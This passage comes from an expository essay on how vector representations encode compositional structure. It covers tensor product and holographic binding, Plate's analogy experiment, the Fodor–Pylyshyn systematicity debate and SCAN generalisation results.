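The grid contains neither original vector, but anyone who has one of them can use the grid to recover the other. Multiplying each number in the first column by the matching entry of the first vector and adding the products gives 0.1 × 0.07 + 0.3 × 0.21 + 0.2 × 0.14 = 0.098. Dividing this by the dot product of the first vector with itself, 0.14, gives 0.7, the first entry of the second vector. The other columns give 0.4 and 0.6 in the same way.

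To represent a whole structure, Smolensky adds up its bindings. With "agent" for the one who acts and "patient" for the one acted on, "Spot bit Jane" becomes

bite ⊗ relation + spot ⊗ agent + jane ⊗ patient

If the role vectors are orthonormal, the procedure for recovering a filler also works on this sum. Using it with the agent role returns Spot, because the other two bindings contribute nothing. Exact recovery is still possible when the role vectors aren't at right angles, as long as none of them is a weighted sum of the others, but the readout becomes more sensitive to noise as the role vectors become more alike.

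A role need not be a position. Smolensky's *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* describes a model of the English past tense in which the vowel of "week" fills the role "preceded by w and followed by k". That role is itself a tensor product of the vectors for the two neighbouring sounds.

### The similarity of two structures

The cosine between two such sums depends on the similarities of their fillers and roles. For a single pair of bindings, the dot product adds up all the products of matching entries, and these separate into a part for the fillers and a part for the roles:

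(f ⊗ r) · (g ⊗ q) = Σᵢ Σⱼ (fᵢ rⱼ)(gᵢ qⱼ) = (Σᵢ fᵢ gᵢ)(Σⱼ rⱼ qⱼ) = (f · g)(r · q)

Now let structure S have bindings f₁ ⊗ r₁, f₂ ⊗ r₂ and so on, and let T have bindings g₁ ⊗ q₁, g₂ ⊗ q₂ and so on. Since the dot product of two sums is the sum of the dot products of their terms,

S · T = Σₘ Σₙ (fₘ · gₙ)(rₘ · qₙ)

Each pair of bindings, one from S and one from T, contributes the similarity of their fillers times the similarity of their roles.

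The dot product of "Spot bit Jane" and "Spot bit John" is the sum of nine comparisons, one for each pairing of a filler and role in the first sentence with a filler and role in the second. With orthonormal fillers and roles, each comparison gives 1 if both filler and role match and 0 otherwise. The relation and the agent match, so the dot product is 2. Each sentence vector has length √3, so the cosine is 2/3. "Spot bit Jane" and "Jane bit Spot" match only in the relation, so their cosine is 1/3. The table compares these results with those from simply adding the three word vectors.

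| Compared with "Spot bit Jane" | Cosine, addition | Cosine, tensor products |
|---|---|---|
| Spot bit John | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Jane bit Spot | 1 | 1/3 |
| Jane chased Spot | 2/3 | 0 |

Mitchell and Lapata note that simple models of "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" typically either fail to distinguish the sentences, as addition does, or fail to capture that they involve the same people. Tensor products with orthogonal roles have the second fault. In the last row of the table, the vectors for "Spot bit Jane" and "Jane chased Spot" are at right angles, even though both sentences involve the same dog and the same person.

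Role vectors that are somewhat alike give intermediate results. If the agent and patient vectors have cosine s, then "Spot bit Jane" has cosine (1 + 2s)/3 with "Jane bit Spot" and 2s/3 with "Jane chased Spot". Its cosine with "Spot bit John" stays at 2/3. Swapping the participants therefore changes the sentence vector as much as replacing Jane with John when s = ½, and less when s is above ½. If all three roles have the same vector, the scheme gives the same cosines as addition.

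Concatenation is also a special case of the tensor product, with role vectors that are all zeros except for a single 1. The plain code for coloured shapes, where the red square was [1, 0, 1, 0], is of this kind. Replacing the role vectors (1, 0) for colour and (0, 1) for shape with (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), which are also orthonormal, gives these vectors:

- red square: [1.4, 0.2, 0, 0]
- red circle: [0.6, 0.8, 0.8, −0.6]
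- blue circle: [0, 0, 1.4, 0.2]

The red square and the red circle no longer have the same number in any position, but their cosine is still 0.5, and the cosine between the red square and the blue circle is still 0. A concatenative code and a functional one can therefore have exactly the same cosines, so van Gelder's distinction makes no difference to closeness here.

### Conditions for the shared-part criterion

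The derivation shows when a vector space obeys the narrower shared-part criterion, on which giving two items the same filler in some role makes them more similar, other things being equal. Suppose that two structures have the same K roles, that the role vectors are orthonormal, and that every filler vector has length 1. All comparisons between different roles vanish, and

cos(S, T) = (f₁ · g₁ + f₂ · g₂ + … + f_K · g_K) / K

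A shared filler contributes exactly 1 to the sum, more than two different fillers in the same role can. So sharing a filler always raises the cosine, and the red square is closer to the red circle than to the blue circle. This holds even when different fillers resemble each other. If red has a cosine of 0.5 with orange and is at right angles to blue, the red square has a cosine of 0.75 with the orange square and 0.5 with the blue square.

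These conditions are sufficient, but the role vectors can differ in length. A longer role vector gives its role more weight, much like the weights in Tversky's contrast model. Tripling the shape numbers in the earlier example gave shape more weight, yet the red square stayed closer to the red circle than to the blue circle. Fillers of unequal length cause more trouble. A long shared filler raises the dot product but also lengthens the whole vector, so the cosine, which divides by that length, can fall. If role vectors overlap, a filler can add to the similarity even when it has different roles in the two representations.

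A part must also have the same vector wherever it occurs, a condition that is easy to overlook because it is built into the notation. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* includes it in a strict definition of compositionality, under which a system must use the same representations of Jo, Sam and the two roles in "Jo loves Sam" and "Sam loves Jo", and the same function to combine them. Tensor products built from fixed vectors meet this condition, but words in ordinary language may not. Mitchell and Lapata point out that a good neighbour who is a lawyer is not necessarily a good lawyer, since the meaning of "good" varies with the noun. Using a single vector for "good" would make the vectors for "good neighbour" and "good lawyer" more alike than the phrases' meanings are.

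### Binding parts directly to each other

So far, each part has had its own role. If the parts are instead multiplied together, as in red ⊗ circle, and the vectors for circle and square are at right angles, the shared colour does not bring a red circle closer to a red square.

In *Tensors and compositionality in neural systems*, Martin and Doumas (2019) tested people on a similar case. A cactus and a penguin are not much alike, but a fuzzy cactus and a fuzzy penguin are both fuzzy. People judged things that shared a role to be similar, even when they had judged the same things dissimilar in isolation. The similarity between the tensor products for "fuzzy cactus" and "fuzzy penguin" depended only on the similarity between cactus and penguin, so it was close to zero. Martin and Doumas conclude that neural systems that bind with tensor products cannot approximate how people represent combinations.

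Holyoak and Hummel (2000), in *The Proper Treatment of Symbols in a Connectionist Architecture*, had made the same complaint in more general terms. The cosine of two bindings is the cosine of their fillers times the cosine of their roles, so two bindings are similar only if both their fillers and their roles are similar. The bindings for John running and John eating can therefore have a cosine of 0, even though John is the same person in both. Oddly, two bindings are also identical if their fillers are exact opposites, with cosine −1, and so are their roles, since −1 × −1 = 1.

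Holyoak and Hummel prefer to bind fillers to roles by timing. In their model, the units for John fire in step with the units for "lover" and out of step with those for Mary and "beloved". This adds the filler and role vectors, which occupy separate units, and timing keeps the bindings apart. Under addition, two bindings are similar if either their fillers or their roles are similar. With vectors of equal length, Bill walking and Bill eating have a cosine of 1/2 even if walking and eating have nothing in common. Because firing patterns are temporary, Holyoak and Hummel accept that long-term memory needs another code, and they suggest combinations of role and filler. Kleyko and colleagues add that timing works poorly for structures nested several levels deep.

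The objection to multiplication applies to a system that stores *only* the product of two parts. Binding each part to its own role avoids the problem for a single object. The vector for the fuzzy cactus, fuzzy ⊗ texture + cactus ⊗ kind, has a cosine of 1/2 with the corresponding vector for the penguin. Scenes with several objects are harder. Adding colour and shape bindings gives a green square and a blue triangle the same code as a green triangle and a blue square. Binding each colour to its shape instead, as in green ⊗ square + blue ⊗ triangle, puts the vectors for the two scenes at right angles, although the scenes contain the same colours and shapes.

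A code can include both kinds of information. One such code starts with the four properties, each bound to its role, and attaches the two products of colour and shape. Each scene's vector then has six components of equal length. The two scenes share four of them, so their cosine is 2/3. The same method gives the fuzzy cactus and the fuzzy penguin a cosine of 1/3. The designer can change these values by weighting the components, so the similarity of two scenes depends on the designer's choices as much as on binding.

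### Holographic reduced representations

Tensor products get large quickly. Binding two vectors of 2,048 numbers each produces about 4.2 million numbers, and binding the result to a third vector of that size produces about 8.6 billion. Plate avoided this growth with holographic reduced representations, in which the composite is the same size as each of its parts, so it can serve as a filler in a larger structure.

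The operation behind them is circular convolution, written here as ⊛. For vectors x and y with n entries numbered from 0,

(x ⊛ y)ⱼ = Σₖ xₖ yⱼ₋ₖ

where the subscripts wrap round, so that −1 means n − 1. In effect, convolution computes the tensor product and then adds up its entries along diagonals that wrap round the edge of the grid. With the nine products in the grid above, the three sums are

- 0.07 + 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.33
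- 0.04 + 0.21 + 0.12 = 0.37
- 0.06 + 0.12 + 0.14 = 0.32

so the composite of the two three-number vectors is (0.33, 0.37, 0.32).

To recover a filler, Plate convolves the composite with an approximate inverse of the role vector, formed by keeping the vector's first entry in place and reversing the order of the rest. The result is the filler plus noise. A system can remove the noise by comparing the result with the vectors of all known items and choosing the closest.

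This works because Plate's basic vectors have many entries, all drawn at random. Independent random vectors with thousands of entries are almost always nearly perpendicular. With 2,048 entries, the cosine between two such vectors typically differs from zero by about 1/√2048, or 0.02. Kleyko and colleagues point out that a space of D dimensions has only D mutually perpendicular directions, but that the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with D. A system can therefore add new symbols without enlarging its vectors.

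Holyoak and Hummel object that compression makes recovery ambiguous, since many tensor products yield the same compressed vector. That is true of arbitrary tensors, but a system that only has to choose among known items does not need to reconstruct the whole tensor. Its accuracy is limited instead by noise, which grows with the number of bindings in the sum.

Convolution approximately inherits the similarity rule of the tensor product. *Cross-Layer Design of Vector-Symbolic Computing*, a 2025 hardware paper, gives one case, in which binding two vectors to the same third vector leaves their similarity about the same. Binding red to both circle and square therefore brings them no closer. Convolution also ignores order, so spot ⊛ jane equals jane ⊛ spot. Plate distinguishes biter from bitten by giving each verb its own role vectors, such as one for the agent of biting.

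### Plate's experiment

Plate wanted to search memory for analogies with little computation. MAC/FAC, an existing model of how people are reminded of stories, first counted surface features to select a few candidates, then searched for a detailed structural match. The first stage didn't take into account who did what to whom, so Plate asked whether a single dot product could reflect some of this structure.

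The story to match was "Spot bit Jane, causing Jane to flee from Spot". Plate built each individual's vector by adding a vector for its kind, such as person or dog, to a random vector of its own. The vectors for two people therefore have a cosine of about 0.5, and those for a person and a dog have a cosine of about 0. Spot, Fido and Rover are dogs, Felix is a cat, Mort is a mouse, and the other characters are people. The table gives average dot products over 100 runs, each with new random vectors of 2,048 numbers. The last column comes from a later version of the experiment.

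| Type of match | Story in memory | Plain | With context |
|---|---|---|---|
| literal | Fido bit John, causing John to flee from Fido | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| analogy with kinds exchanged | Fred bit Rover, causing Rover to flee from Fred | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| true analogy | Felix bit Mort, causing Mort to flee from Felix | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| surface | John fled from Fido, causing Fido to bite John | 0.47 | 0.53 |
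| false analogy | Mort bit Felix, causing Mort to flee from Felix | 0.39 | 0.39 |

The plain vectors give different scores to the literal match and the surface match, which has the same kinds of participant but reverses cause and effect. MAC/FAC's first stage would have scored these two matches equally. But the plain vectors give the true analogy and the false one the same score.

The similarity rule explains both results. Plate's vector for a story is a sum of six components, scaled to length 1: the relation "cause", the two participants, the biting, the fleeing, the biting in the role of cause, and the fleeing in the role of effect. The components are nearly at right angles to each other and equally long, so the dot product of two stories is roughly the average similarity of their corresponding components. In the true analogy, "cause" scores 1 and the participants score 0. The biting consists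 of a verb, a biter and a victim. Only the verb matches, so the biting scores 1/3, as do the other three components. The average is (1 + 0 + 4/3)/6 ≈ 0.39. The false analogy gives the same sum, because Felix and Mort are so unlike Spot and Jane that it makes no difference which of them bites.

For the literal match, the participants score 1/2 and the last four components score 2/3 each, so the average is (1 + 1/2 + 8/3)/6 = 0.69, close to the 0.70 that Plate measured. For the surface match, the biting and the fleeing also score 2/3 each, but they have swapped causal roles, so the last two components score 0 and the average is 0.47.

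Plate's remedy was to add context to each filler. In the biting event, Spot's vector becomes an equal blend of Spot and "something fled from", and in the fleeing event, a blend of Spot and "something that bites". Felix also bites and is fled from, so the blended vectors for Spot and Felix have a cosine of about 1/2, although their original vectors had nothing in common. This raises the score of each event from 1/3 to 2/3, and that of the true analogy from 0.39 to 0.61. In the false analogy, the biter is also the one who flees, so the contexts don't match and the score stays at 0.39. With context in all the stories, every analogous story ranked above every non-analogous one in all 100 runs.

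When Plate added context only to the stories in memory and not to the story being matched, the true and false analogies tied again at 0.39. Someone searching memory can therefore change how much roles count by changing the vector for the story being matched, without recoding everything in memory.

The method still fails on a case that Plate describes, in which two dogs bite two boys and each boy flees from the dog that did *not* bite him. Plate's contexts cannot distinguish this from a story in which each boy flees from the dog that bit him, because in both stories each boy is bitten and flees, and each dog bites and is fled from. Adding up the two bitings gives twice the verb, plus both dogs as biters and both boys as victims, with no record of which dog bit which boy. This is the superposition catastrophe again, but with whole events. Plate's contexts are enough only when no two characters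 fill the same set of roles.

Plate also concedes that a sum of matches is a less suitable measure of similarity for longer stories. *Learning to See Analogies* (2020) criticizes the representations more broadly for still being built from prefabricated symbols and structures. Plate chose the roles, decided that two dogs should be similar, and wrote down who filled each role. The experiment therefore shows that closeness can reflect structure in a vector of fixed size, but not whether a trained network would arrive at such a code.

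### Are concepts vectors?

Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues argued in *Why concepts are (probably) vectors* (2024) that people represent concepts as vectors, or points in a space with very many dimensions. Psychologists have described concepts as typical examples, definitions, bundles of relations and parts of theories, and have evidence for several of these descriptions. Piantadosi and colleagues argue that vectors can accommodate them all. For instance, the vector for "robin" can lie closer to "bird" than the vector for "penguin" does, which fits the finding that people classify typical examples faster.

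To show that vectors can also handle structure, they give a scheme that binds two vectors by multiplying their matching entries, written ⊙. Adding Virginia ⊙ Washington to Texas ⊙ Johnson stores two presidents' birthplaces in one vector, and dividing the sum by the vector for Johnson gives Texas plus noise. They also suggest that binding "cause" to its arguments could be as simple as adding vectors. Addition alone can't be enough, because "the lightning caused the fire" and "the fire caused the lightning" would then have the same vector.

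The main argument for vectors is that they are flexible enough to represent human concepts, but this flexibility makes the argument hard to test. If vectors can encode trees, graphs and whole programming languages, as Piantadosi and colleagues say, few findings about human concepts could count against them. Their article lists as an open question what evidence could distinguish vector-based models from the alternatives. It aims to show how one format could have the merits of both vectors and symbols, so it does not present the two as rivals.

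Piantadosi and colleagues also acknowledge a conflict between binding and similarity. Many binding schemes use random vectors because these are nearly at right angles and so don't interfere, but random vectors don't reflect the similarity between a robin and a sparrow. In the presidents example, suppose the vectors for Washington and Johnson had a cosine of 0.5 because both men were presidents. With entries of 1 and −1, asking for Johnson's birthplace would then return Texas together with Virginia at half strength. This is less of a problem in Plate's stories because the individuals are only fillers, retrieved with random role vectors. A president, by contrast, can be either the item retrieved, as when someone asks who was born in Texas, or the cue, as when someone asks where Johnson was born.

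Piantadosi and colleagues suggest that each task might use its own projection of a shared concept vector, with one for judging similarity and another for combining concepts. If so, the cosine between whole vectors could differ from the similarity that a person or network uses, because it would include dimensions that matter only for other tasks.

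## Why was it argued that networks lack compositional structure?

Plate chose the parts and the binding operation by hand. Connectionists, the researchers of the 1980s who modelled thinking with neural networks, usually hoped to do without structured symbols altogether. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued that this could not work as a theory of the mind. Their argument has three premises:

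1. Thought is systematic, which means that the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think its rearrangements. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. Symbol systems explain this, because their complex representations contain constituents that the system can rearrange.
3. Neural networks do not explain it, because a network can be systematic but need not be.

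They concluded that the mind is not a neural network at the level of thoughts. They allowed that the brain's neurons might form a network that implements a symbol system, meaning it carries out the system's operations.

### Phrase books, tapes and nodes

Fodor and Pylyshyn support the claim that thought is systematic by comparing a traveller who memorises a phrase book with a native speaker. The traveller can learn any entry without the rest, and so might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers don't have such gaps. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that no one has a "punctate" mind either, one that can think only a collection of unrelated thoughts. They expect animals to be systematic too. They bet, without experiments to back it, that an animal that can learn to choose the picture where the square is larger than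 the triangle can also learn to choose the one where the triangle is larger.

For symbol systems, the explanation is the one linguists give for sentences. If "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases, "loves" is a verb, and a sentence can consist of a noun phrase, a verb and a noun phrase, then "John loves the girl", "the girl loves John", "John loves John" and "the girl loves the girl" are all sentences. Anyone who knows the rule and the words therefore knows all four. Fodor and Pylyshyn hold that thoughts work the same way, so the mental representation of John loving the girl has the same parts as that of the girl loving John.

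This also requires each part to have a stable meaning, which the words in an idiom lack. Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore accept a restricted form of the shared-part criterion, on which common constituents make two thoughts related in meaning only to the extent that the constituents mean the same in both. Smolensky had denied that constituents keep the same meaning across contexts, suggesting that "coffee" is represented differently in "can with coffee" and "man with coffee", with only a family resemblance between the two representations. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that if "slower" meant something slightly different each time, it would not strictly follow from "turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are slower than Ferraris" that turtles are slower than Ferraris.

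Their case against networks starts from a simple machine in which one node, labelled "A&B", excites another, labelled "A". The machine gets from "A and B" to "A", but the first node does not contain the second. The labels are only for the reader, and the machine would run the same way without them. An engineer could add a node for "C&D" without linking it to "C". By contrast, a symbol machine that writes P whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears on its tape handles both cases by the same rule. They say that spreading each node over many units makes no difference, because a pattern of activity can have many units without having meaningful parts.

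The argument is an inference to the best explanation, and Fodor and Pylyshyn say that no other explanation seems to be available. Critics can therefore argue either that symbols explain less than Fodor and Pylyshyn claim or that networks explain more.

*How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts an attack of the first kind by the philosopher Ken Aizawa, who pointed out that compositional symbols do not guarantee systematicity either. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, give the example of a grammar with a rule that only Ann can introduce people. It would generate "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" but not "Bill introduced Ann to Claire", although it has all the parts of the second sentence. They reply that the restriction makes the grammar more complicated, so symbol systems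 are systematic by default. This is reasonable, but it weakens the argument. Symbols explain systematicity only if we also assume that minds have simple grammars, and real grammars do contain such restrictions. English, for example, allows "she saw him" but not "him saw she".

### Do parts inside a vector do any work?

Smolensky tried to show that a network could have its own kind of constituents. Any network that can build the tensor product representation of "John loves the girl" from its parts can also build the one for "the girl loves John".

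Fodor and Pylyshyn criticise a proposal to represent the thought that John loves the girl by three features: John-agent, loves and the-girl-patient. If each feature is a primitive, John-agent is no more related to John-patient than to "has a handle". If each feature also has its own unit, the vectors for "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" have a cosine of 1/3, because they share only "loves". Tensor products give the same cosine when the fillers are orthogonal to one another and so are the roles. The two schemes have the same geometry, so cosines between whole sentences could not distinguish them, but only Smolensky's has a procedure that builds John-agent and John-patient from a single vector for John.

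Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, posed a dilemma for Smolensky. If connectionists cannot explain systematicity, their theory of the mind is inadequate. If they explain it with processes that respond to the constituents of representations, they have only described how to implement a symbol system.

Fodor and McLaughlin also denied that Smolensky's vectors have the right kind of constituents. According to Aydede's *Language of Thought* (1997), they stipulated that one expression is a classical constituent of another only if it occurs whenever the other does. Writing "John loves the girl" requires writing "John", but a network can be in the state for the whole sentence without being in the state for John. They inferred that John's vector cannot cause anything, because it is absent. Aydede objects that they treat this as obvious and never argue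 for it.

A small calculation suggests that they were wrong about causes. In the rotated code for coloured shapes given earlier, the red square is [1.4, 0.2, 0, 0] and the red circle is [0.6, 0.8, 0.8, −0.6]. The blue square is [0.8, −0.6, 0.6, 0.8] and the blue circle is [0, 0, 1.4, 0.2]. No entry is the same in both red items. Now connect these four entries to one further unit with weights 0.6, 0.8, 0 and 0. It computes

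- red square: 0.6 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 1
- red circle: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1
- blue square: 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0
- blue circle: 0

The unit responds to redness in one step, without the network having to reconstruct the vector for red. What happens next depends on the colour but not on the shape. If "redness" is only a description of the four numbers that cause the response, then the symbols in a symbolic program are likewise only a description of the computer's voltages.

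David Chalmers tested the same point with a trained network. He first trained a recursive auto-associative memory, which learns to compress a sequence of words into one vector and unpack it again, to encode active and passive sentences. A second network then learned to turn the vector for a passive sentence into the vector for its active counterpart without unpacking it. Chalmers thought this refuted Fodor and McLaughlin, but Aydede thinks it remained unknown whether such networks were sensitive to structure in the full sense.

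Aydede also argues that even if Smolensky had succeeded, he would not have produced a rival to the language of thought. By Fodor and Pylyshyn's own definition, a system is classical if its representations have combinatorial structure and its processes respond to that structure, however it stores the parts. On this view, Smolensky can answer the charge that the parts do nothing only by accepting the other half of the dilemma, that his network implements a classical system. But "implementation" is then a much less damaging label, since it would cover any network that succeeds, including ones that work quite unlike a conventional computer.

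### Does the argument prove too much?

Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, objected that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument applies even to networks that they agree have compositional structure. Engineers can build a neural network that implements a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and a Turing machine can manipulate symbols compositionally, so some networks have compositional structure. But Fodor and Pylyshyn argue first that networks with one unit per concept lack it, then that spreading concepts over many units makes no difference. Those two cases include every network, and nothing in the argument exempts the ones that implement symbol systems. Chalmers compares this to a scientist who claims to prove that life could not arise on any planet and, when reminded of the Earth, says the proof applies only to other planets.

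Chalmers argues that Fodor and Pylyshyn go wrong when they extend their argument from single units to distributed patterns. They show that a distributed pattern *can* lack meaningful parts, but they would need to show that it *must*. If each concept has one fixed unit, "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" activate the same units. But a distributed pattern for John can change with John's place in the sentence, and so encode who loves whom.

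If the pattern for John can change freely from one sentence to another, the representations of two sentences about John need not be close together, and it is less clear that they share a constituent at all. Tensor products avoid this problem because the pattern changes according to a fixed rule.

The objection succeeds against the claim that no network can have compositional structure. It has less force against the third premise as stated above, which says only that *being a network* does not explain systematicity. A network that implements a Turing machine is not a counterexample to that premise, because its program explains why it is systematic. Chalmers also discusses a related reading, on which the argument concerns all non-classical systems, and replies that the argument then simply assumes that such systems cannot be compositional. This reply is fair too, because even if networks in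 general need not be systematic, some particular kind of network might have to be.

### From cats to dogs

Some connectionists gave a different explanation, based on similarity between constituents. If a network's vectors for "cat" and "dog" are alike, whatever it learns about sentences with "cat" should carry over to sentences with "dog". Unlike the shared-part criterion, this proposal relies on similarity between different parts, which is meant to explain how a network handles new wholes correctly.

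The simplest case shows why this can work. Take a single output unit that adds up its weighted inputs, with all weights starting at zero, and train it on one example to respond with 1 to "cat". If all word vectors have length 1, the usual training method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, makes the weights equal to the vector for "cat". The response to any other word is then

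response to w = cat · w = cos(cat, w)

If "dog" has a cosine of 0.9 with "cat", the unit's response to "dog" is 0.9. Its response to a word at right angles to "cat" is 0.

Niklasson and van Gelder tested the idea on logic in 1994. They trained a network to turn formulas such as "P implies Q" into the equivalent "not P, or Q", using vector encodings of the formulas that another network had learned. The trained network also transformed formulas containing S, a symbol absent from its training. Critics pointed out that its training had included every combination of the other symbols, that special markers identified the role of each symbol, and that the vector for S happened to lie between those for P and Q. The similarity that supported the generalisation was partly luck. In *On being systematically connectionist*, Niklasson and van Gelder remarked that no major defender of the classical view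 had conceded in print that connectionists had met the challenge.

Phillips (2000), in *Constituent similarity and systematicity*, tested the proposal most thoroughly, mostly by analysing examples. Someone who hears that John painted the chair red can say what colour the chair is, and can do the same for green or blue. A network could do this if it had already learned similar vectors for the colours, for example by learning to name them. Suppose it represents colours with three units and the rest of the sentence with two. It then has (2 + 3) × 3 = 15 weights into its three output units. Phillips asks for one training example per weight, but five sufficiently varied examples can fix all 15 weights, because each example specifies all three outputs. Either way, the number of examples needed depends on how compact the code is rather than on how many colours there are.

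Then John paints the chair *mango*. People easily answer "mango", even if they know it only as a fruit. A network of this kind can't if the vector for mango is at right angles to the vectors for all the colours. When the weights start at zero, training on the colours teaches the network to copy only the part of a vector that lies in the directions the colours occupy. The network copies a new colour in full, but mango has no part in those directions, so the output is zero.

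Phillips considers several ways to rescue the proposal. One is that mangoes and colours might have similar vectors because people learn to identify both. But an English speaker who hears that John painted the chair *aka* can answer "aka" to a question about the sentence without ever having met the word, which is Japanese for red. Another is that the similarity might lie in the word's familiar letters. But the network would then need practice with other unfamiliar words in the same position before it could handle "aka", whereas people need none.

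The mango example is weaker than the "aka" example because it depends on the network's training data. A network trained on descriptions of paint might well place its vector for "mango" close to its vectors for colours. The "aka" example avoids this problem because the speaker has no previous experience of the whole word.

A better defence is to let the sentence change the word's vector. Bodén and Niklasson trained a network on the facts that Ernie, a bird, can fly and Bo, a fish, cannot. When they added that Jack can fly, further training moved Jack's vector, which had started at random, close to Ernie's. Similarly, "John painted the chair aka" might move the vector for "aka" towards the vectors for colours. Phillips replies that this gives up the original explanation, because the similarity now results from working out the word's meaning from its context. Phillips is right that the similarity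 wasn't there before the task, but once Jack's vector has moved, its closeness to Ernie's could still let the network apply to Jack what it learned about Ernie. Similarity may therefore explain that last step, even if it can't explain how the vector moved.

Phillips's other objection is that similarity relates only two things at a time. In a task called transverse patterning, a person learns that A leads to B, B to C and C to A. After practice with a few sets of three, one pair from a new set should be enough to work out the rest. Suppose the new set contains a triangle, a square and a circle, and the triangle leads to the square. A network that relies on similarity might answer "pentagon" when shown the square, because a square has one more side than a triangle and a pentagon has one more than a square. The right answer is "circle", which depends on the third shape and can't be found by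 comparing the triangle with the square.

Phillips shows that a network could solve the task in another way, by placing the three items at equal distances around a circle:

A = (1, 0), B = (−½, √3/2), C = (−½, −√3/2)

A set of weights that rotates every vector by 120 degrees takes A to B, B to C and C back to A. Each pair of items has a cosine of −½, so all three are equally similar, and their similarity does not indicate which follows which. The rotation encodes that order, and it can be reused for any new set whose members take the three positions. Phillips does not claim that a network would reliably learn this rotation. With other arrangements of the items' vectors, a network can get the first pair right and a later one wrong.

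The evidence about people is also indirect, because Phillips cites a study of a harder task, in which people solved new versions perfectly by the fourth set, and assumes they would do as well on transverse patterning.

Binding offers a more general solution to the mango problem. A network can bind whatever word follows "painted the chair" to the role of colour and recover the word later, even if it resembles no known colour. Phillips proposes combining the two mechanisms. Familiar words and contexts would determine which role is relevant, and binding would then put an arbitrary filler into it. Phillips accepts that similarity between constituents would explain much of what people do with familiar words, but it would not explain their ability to use a word in a role where they have never met it.

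### Four sentences and a lookup table

Even if a network handled every combination correctly, that would not settle whether it has compositional structure. Goodale and Mascarenhas explain why with a language of four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. If R means "saw", a is John and b is Mary, then aRb means that John saw Mary. One speaker might build the sentences from two names and a verb, while another might use a lookup table that pairs each unanalysed sentence with its meaning. Both speakers behave identically, and the table is probably more efficient for such a small language.

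The table and the grammar differ in which other languages they allow. A table can have any row missing, so there are 15 possible tables with at least one sentence. A grammar that allows any name, then R, then any name produces only three languages: aRa alone, bRb alone, or all four sentences. With ten names there are 100 sentences and 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 possible tables, but such a grammar still produces only 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 languages. If every speaker has the complete set, the grammar explains why nobody has aRb without bRa, while the table leaves this a coincidence because any row could have been missing.

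*Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) draws the corresponding distinction between systematic behaviour and systematic representations in modern networks. Mistakes are not conclusive evidence about representations either. Goodale and Mascarenhas note that someone who has had a bad experience with a man called Bill may react differently to a sentence about Bill, even though their grasp of the language is systematic.

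A connectionist could answer that the table is full because every speaker heard all four sentences. This would explain the pattern by the speakers' history instead of the structure of their minds. It is easy to test, because if bRa is left out of training, a learner that only memorises rows will fail on it. Success would rule out plain memorisation, but a network might succeed because the vectors for a and b are alike, which is not the explanation Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. Phillips adds that the answer depends on what counts as part of the architecture. Wires and weights alone are compatible with any pattern of abilities, but a network with its learning procedure may acquire several abilities from one change to its weights.

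Changing a system's internals can provide evidence unavailable from its outputs alone. If a speaker builds sentences from parts, altering how they represent a should affect aRa, aRb and bRa together, but not bRb. The lookup table has no representation of a to alter, and changing one row leaves the other three unchanged.

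## Do networks trained on small languages handle new combinations?

A held-out combination test checks whether a network that has learned some combinations of parts can handle others. The experimenter leaves certain combinations out of the training data, such as bRa in the language with four sentences, but makes sure every part still occurs there. The network is then tested on the combinations that were left out.

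Passing the test doesn't show what the network has learned. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) point out in *Compositionality decomposed* that any network that succeeds on new items must be building its answers from something it met in training. The important question is whether it uses the parts and rules of the language. For example, a network could answer "jump left twice and walk" by joining the memorised answers to "jump left twice" and "walk", without knowing what "twice" means.

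Failure is also ambiguous, because the whole task may be hard for the network. Researchers therefore usually test the network on a random sample of unseen items as well. If it does well on those but badly on the held-out combinations, the combinations are probably the problem.

### Jumping twice

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a language of 20,910 commands built from 13 words. Each command translates into exactly one sequence of actions. "Turn left twice" becomes LTURN LTURN, and "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. They trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time, turn it into a vector and produce the actions one by one. The table gives the best network's score on each test.

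| Commands kept out of training | Accuracy on them |
|---|---|
| a random fifth | 99.8% |
| all commands that need 24 or more actions | 20.8% |
| all combinations containing "turn left" | 90.3% |
| all combinations containing "jump" | 1.2% |

The random test is easier than it looks. When Lake and Baroni trained a network on only 2% of the commands, it got about 54% of the others right. But every command without "and" or "after" that appeared in the test, alone or as half of a longer command, had also appeared in training, eight times on average. Much of the test therefore consisted of joining two familiar halves.

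On long commands, the networks tended to stop too early. This explained only some of their errors, because the best network still got just 60.2% right when Lake and Baroni forced it to produce the correct number of actions.

The last two rows of the table are the most informative. In both, training included the command on its own many times, along with combinations of the other commands. But LTURN also appears in other translations, such as LTURN WALK for "walk left", so the network had practised using it in sequences, whereas JUMP appeared only as the translation of "jump".

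The networks' vectors showed a similar difference. In one network trained without combinations of "jump", the vector for "run" had a cosine of 0.73 with "look" and 0.65 with "walk". The closest training command to "run twice" was "look twice", at 0.72. But the cosine between "jump" and any other training command was at most 0.15. The closest training command to "jump twice" was "walk and walk", at 0.19. "Run twice" was not among the five closest, the fifth of which was at 0.11, so its cosine with "jump twice" was at most 0.11, even though both commands contain "twice".

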